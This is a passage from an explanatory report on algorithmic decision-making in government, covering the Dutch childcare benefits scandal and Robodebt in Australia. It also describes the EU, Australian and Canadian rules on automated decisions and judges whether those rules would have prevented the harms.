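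Amnesty also called the model a "black box". It was opaque to the officials and the parents, but its method was fairly simple. The data protection authority obtained scorecards that listed the points for each indicator, so the tax authority could have told a parent what had raised her score.

The Dutch government promised €30,000 to every parent harmed by the all-or-nothing rule or the excessive pursuit of fraud. By mid-2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 had received at least that sum. Roughly 40,000 victims had been recognised by 2025, and settling larger losses has continued into 2026.

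### SyRI and the data protection rules

In February 2020 the Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind a different system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), for violating the right to private life. SyRI combined government data on people's work, taxes and benefits to flag possible fraud. Authorities used it only in neighbourhoods with many poor households, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, so the court could not check whether it discriminated. The Wisconsin court had been much more lenient about similar secrecy, responding with a written warning.

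The same reasoning would have put the childcare model at risk, but people could not challenge a model they did not know about. The ministry released the main documents only in November 2021, after Amnesty's report.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. The Netherlands has a general exception for public tasks, but it does not cover profiling.

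In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice partly closed an apparent gap in Article 22, which seems not to apply when an official makes the final decision. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after a credit agency gave her a poor score. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A score can meet this test without being "determinative", the Loomis court's term for its own limit.

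Whether SCHUFA would have covered the Dutch model depends on the decision in question. Officials who did not know the score could hardly draw strongly on it when they cut a benefit. But selection for inspection alone delayed payment to new applicants, and for a family without other money, a delay of several months can be as serious as a refusal. A court could reasonably treat that delay as an automated decision. The government would answer that selecting a file for inspection is only a preparatory step, and the Court of Justice has not settled whether that is so for benefit checks.

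If Article 22 applies, people can also demand an explanation. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), a telephone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to know, in understandable terms, how her data had been used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the outcome might be. Unlike in Eric Loomis's case, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

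### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk any AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It does not ban benefit scoring in general. The Dutch model would probably have counted as high-risk. Although an agency might argue that a model which only selects claims for checking does none of these things, the Act's exemption for preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile people.

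A public body that uses such a system must:

- assess its impact on fundamental rights before first use, including which groups it may harm and what the body will do if that happens
- give human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
- register its use of the system and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them
- explain, on request, the system's role in a decision with significant effects and the main elements of that decision.

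These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory arrangements as the reason. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the rules for this category of high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter of the Act, but it covers only systems in the same category, so it is probably delayed too. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they were already using into compliance.

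The amendment also allows public bodies that use AI to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin in order to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and with safeguards. Without such data, an agency can delete a nationality indicator and not notice that a proxy has the same effect.

### Would these rules have stopped the 2013 model?

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch privacy regulator, found that the citizenship indicator broke both the GDPR and the privacy law in force before it, so the Netherlands did not need a new rule to ban it. But the regulator began investigating only after a tip in April 2017. That July the tax authority told the regulator that nationality was not a selection criterion. The director of the benefits division did not correct this statement until April 2019, when the indicator was no longer in the childcare model.

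The GDPR did not stop the model in time either. The tax authority stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to handle objections and complaints. Management shut the model down permanently in July 2020, after concluding that the authority had not properly assessed the privacy risks.

The AI Act's impact assessment would have had the best chance of stopping the model in its original form, because staff would have had to address the citizenship indicator before launch, and registration would have revealed the model's existence to outsiders. But the tax authority could still have removed that indicator, kept the one based on the citizen service number and launched the model. Agencies carry out their own assessments, and the tax authority believed its indicators were justified.

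The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, a Dutch advisory body, proposed a much stricter rule in May 2026, calling on the government to halt data-driven profiling. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee responsible, argues in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that agencies should use random samples or, where possible, check everyone. An agency that still wants to profile people should first have to prove that the method is effective and does not discriminate. Ghebreab also says that random sampling works at least as well as profiling. That is doubtful as a general claim, since a good model should find more errors per check, but agencies have rarely shown that their models are good.

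The commission pointed to a more recent failure at the student finance agency, which had checked students with a migration background more often for misuse of grants. The agency selected students by age, type of education and distance from their parents' home, and did not use nationality.

The commission repeated its call in its final report, according to *Commission*, an article in the Delft university newspaper Delta. The government has already rejected a milder measure. Parliament had asked for the commission's discrimination test, a self-assessment for public bodies, to be made compulsory, but the home affairs minister refused, DutchNews (2026) reports.

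If the commission's rule had applied in 2013, the tax authority could not have launched the model without evidence that it worked and did not discriminate. But none of these restrictions on profiling or AI would have protected parents from the all-or-nothing rule, which officials applied by hand.

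## Robodebt in Australia and the rules proposed after it

The Australian government built an unlawful rule into a computer system and used the system to claim debts from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, relied on simple arithmetic and used no risk score or trained model.

### From a tax record to a debt

In Australia, the amount of unemployment or student benefit a person receives depends on what they earn in each fortnight. Recipients reported this income every two weeks to Centrelink, the benefits agency within the Department of Human Services. The tax office had its own records of what employers had paid them, and Robodebt compared the two. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment on the first class settlement, set out the steps:

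1. The system took a person's income from the tax records and spread it evenly across the fortnights of the period under review.
2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the department sent an automatic letter asking the person to confirm or update their income by a deadline.
4. If the person did not reply, or could not explain the difference with payslips or bank statements, the system assumed that they had really earned the average. It recalculated the benefit and issued a demand for the difference.

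The department could then deduct the money from later benefits, seize a tax refund or take it from a bank account. Some debts went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to find payslips from jobs they had left years before.

Take an invented casual worker who earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit during them. In the other 13 fortnights of the year she has no work, correctly reports an income of zero and receives the full benefit. Her annual income is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. The system would conclude that Centrelink had overpaid her in each benefit fortnight by

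*(A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425*.

Over 13 fortnights that comes to A$5,525, and she owes nothing.

A second woman earns A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claims benefit in 13 of them and falsely reports no income. She does owe A$5,525. Both women have the same annual income, so averaging gives the same result for both.

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which many people who move on and off benefits do not have. An expert witness to the later public inquiry explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging is especially likely to misstate students' earnings because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

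### Why the debts were unlawful

The Social Security Act bases benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, which an annual total does not show. Murphy declared that a debt was invalid if the department had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person earned a constant amount. A person's failure to answer the letter was not evidence of this. The department had reversed the burden of proof, since a government must have grounds for believing that a debt exists before claiming it.

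Officials knew of the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which sets welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes these findings from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. The wider package of welfare measures was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

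IEEE's committee had advised agencies not to automate a policy that had not gone through rulemaking. Public comment might well have exposed the averaging, but the more basic failure was that the software contradicted a rule Parliament had already made.

### Why tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

People with a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. This was the appeal to a human that IEEE's committee wanted, and many who used it won. Murphy counted about 29 rulings against averaging by the end of May 2017. The Royal Commission counted 424 for the scheme, according to the minister Bill Shorten in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

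Each tribunal ruling settled only one case, so the department could cancel or recalculate that person's debt and go on averaging everyone else's income. If it thought a ruling was wrong, it could appeal to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the case public, but it did not appeal. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning", in a passage quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

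The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read the key ruling and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Her point about the workload is fair, but a branch of that size could have had a system for picking out rulings that found a whole programme illegal.

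The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also failed to stop the scheme. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that it was operating lawfully, after an official had misled the investigation.

Individual appeals are a weak remedy for a fault that affects everyone. The 424 successful challenges amount to about one for every thousand people with a debt. Danielle Citron's argument about software errors applies here, because correcting the rule would have had an enormous benefit, but the tribunal could only correct one result at a time.

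### The Amato case

Deanna Amato first heard of her debt when Centrelink took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. It had sent eight letters to her old address. She no longer received benefits, so she had no duty to tell Centrelink she had moved. The agency had averaged her income for 2011–12, decided she had under-reported it while studying, and claimed A$2,754, with a 10 percent penalty.

Amato challenged the debt in the Federal Court in 2019. Centrelink only then used its powers to ask her former employer and her bank what she had earned, although it could have done so before claiming the debt. It found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48, according to the *Explainer* (2019) from Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her.

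In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The department stopped raising debts based on averages alone in November, about a week after Amato's lawyers filed their arguments. The government then conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were all unlawful. The court made orders to that effect on 27 November with both sides' consent, so no judge had to decide a contested case about averaging.

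### Two settlements and several sets of figures

In 2020 the government promised to cancel all debts based on averaging and refund what it had collected. According to Murphy, the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The claims averaged about A$4,000 per person.

The court's figure of 433,000 is the best count of people with debts based on averaging. The class action covered about 648,000 people, but the other 215,000 or so had debts that the department calculated, or later recalculated, from their payslips and bank statements. The Prime Minister of Australia's press statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a third figure of "more than 500,000 victims".

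The first settlement, which Murphy approved in June 2021, added A$112 million, including legal costs, to the refunds. About 394,000 people were eligible for a share. The average share was less than A$300 and mainly compensated people for the government's use of their money. Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

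The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class applied to reopen the settlement. They wanted to sue for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that they knew of or disregarded the likely harm.

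The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025, and Beach approved it in June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the first settlement, including A$475 million for compensation and the cost of outside litigation funding. Most people who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which may include up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. About 116,000 people had registered by the hearing, and the last payments are due by the end of July 2028.

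Beach thought the misfeasance case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the scheme's problems were widely known. But because of the settlement, no court has decided whether the officials committed misfeasance.

### The corruption findings

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its findings on 11 March 2026. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

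The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, who later became prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services. This is consistent with the Royal Commission's finding that Morrison failed to make an obvious enquiry and so allowed Cabinet to be misled, because a minister can fail in that duty without being corrupt. The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to its investigators could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

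### The promised framework

Two recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme deal directly with automated decisions. In recommendation 17.1, the commission called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for them. It said that people should have a clear route to a review, departments should explain on their websites in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 was to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use.

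The Australian Government accepted all the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle, but progress on these two has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) opened a consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. The paper found provisions authorising automated decisions in 46 acts of parliament, with inconsistent safeguards. Most of the systems in use followed simple rules.

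The Attorney-General's Department was leading work on a framework for automated decision-making in 2024. In July 2026 the government again gave the Attorney-General this task, now as one of five AI safety priorities, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) advises departments preparing new legislation that a computer system needs express legal authority to make a decision under an act. The act should also identify, by position, the person ultimately responsible. But express authority would not have made Robodebt lawful. Social security law has allowed computers to make decisions since 2001, and the department still had no power to claim debts it could not prove.

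Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to put both recommendations into law. It would require agencies to tell people when they had used automation, let humans override high-risk decisions and provide a fast review. The Ombudsman would oversee a public register of systems. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was preparing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). The Labor government has a majority in the lower house, so the bill cannot pass there without its votes.

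### Disclosure from December 2026

An amendment to the Privacy Act imposes a narrower duty from 10 December 2026. Government agencies and larger businesses will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make decisions that significantly affect people. They will also have to list the kinds of decisions that a program makes alone or contributes to substantially and directly.

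The duty covers fixed-rule programs as well as trained models, so unlike the American memo on high-impact AI, it would have applied to Robodebt. But it is a weak form of notice, because a privacy policy is a general document and Amato would have had no reason to look at Centrelink's. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which enforces the Act, acknowledges in *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) that the duty gives people no right to individual notice, to request information about a decision, or to contest it. Western Australia's law, in force since July 2026, requires the state's public bodies to give individual notice, and to offer information and human intervention on request.

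Agencies have disclosed little so far about their use of automated decisions. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 federal agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed their use of automation in the information they must publish under freedom of information law. Outside evidence suggested that two more were probably using it. The reviewers found no evidence either way for the other 17, which may not use their authority to automate. The finding is still troubling because none of the 23 had published a policy on automated decisions, and the four that disclosed their use did not explain it clearly.

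### Aged care assessments that staff could not override

In November 2025 the government made a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory for deciding how much home care funding older people receive. A human assessor visits the person and enters the information, and the tool assigns a funding level. Assessors could not change the result, even when they thought it was wrong. Some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had declined were given a lower level of support.

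By mid-2026 the health department had received 834 requests for internal review, and the Ombudsman was investigating complaints. That number does not show how often the tool is wrong, because iTnews does not report how many assessments the tool made or how many reviews succeeded. The Senate passed a bill requiring the tool to support, not replace, assessors' professional judgement. The government then made its own change, but it covers only results that are "clearly incorrect", according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

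That threshold is too high because an assessor who has met the person may have good reasons to prefer a different level without being able to show that the tool's answer is clearly wrong. For most of the tool's first year, the person best placed to notice an error had no authority to correct it. The government can reply that assessors differ and that a fixed tool treats similar people alike, which is a reason to record and check overrides but not to forbid them.

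### Canada's four levels

Canada has had binding rules for federal departments since 2019. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers fixed rules as well as trained models. Before launching a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places it at one of four levels depending on how serious and lasting its effects could be. The Treasury Board has amended the directive several times. The original 2019 text set these requirements:

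| Level | Likely effects | Notice | Explanation | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief | None | General explanation of common results | Not required |
| II | Moderate, short-term | Plain-language notice on the programme's website | On request, after a refusal | Not required |
| III | High, hard to reverse | Published description of how the system works, its data and any audits | With every refusal | A human makes the final decision |
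| IV | Very high, irreversible | As for level III | As for level III | As for level III |

A level IV system also needed the Treasury Board's approval. The levels improve on Australia's privacy duty because people get more protection as the stakes rise. But each department answers the questionnaire about its own system. A department that saw an A$4,000 debt as a moderate, reversible harm could have put Robodebt at level II, where no human has to be involved.

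A higher level might not have helped either, because an official told to treat averaged income as real would have reached the same A$2,754 for Amato as the computer. She needed someone obliged to ask her employer what she had earned. The directive also required departments to consult their lawyers, but Australian officials consulted theirs in 2014 and went ahead anyway.

### What would have stopped Robodebt

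Publishing the business rules, as recommendation 17.1 proposes, would have revealed the averaging in 2015. That might have been enough to stop the scheme, because the document that went to Cabinet hid the averaging. The inquiry also recommended that the version of a proposal ministers see come with any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. This would have put the 2014 warning in front of Cabinet.

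Openness was less effective once the scheme was running. Critics were questioning the accuracy and legality of averaging by the end of 2016, but the government continued for almost three more years. An auditor like the one proposed in recommendation 17.2 would have helped only if it could have ordered a system to stop, or if ministers had felt bound to listen to it.

A better safeguard would be to require agencies either to appeal against a tribunal ruling that a method is unlawful or to stop using the method on anyone. The Royal Commission recommended only that departments tell senior officials about significant rulings and that the tribunal's successor publish them. Under the stricter duty, the department would have had to defend averaging in public or give it up after Carney's first ruling in March 2017. It did not give it up until more than two and a half years later.
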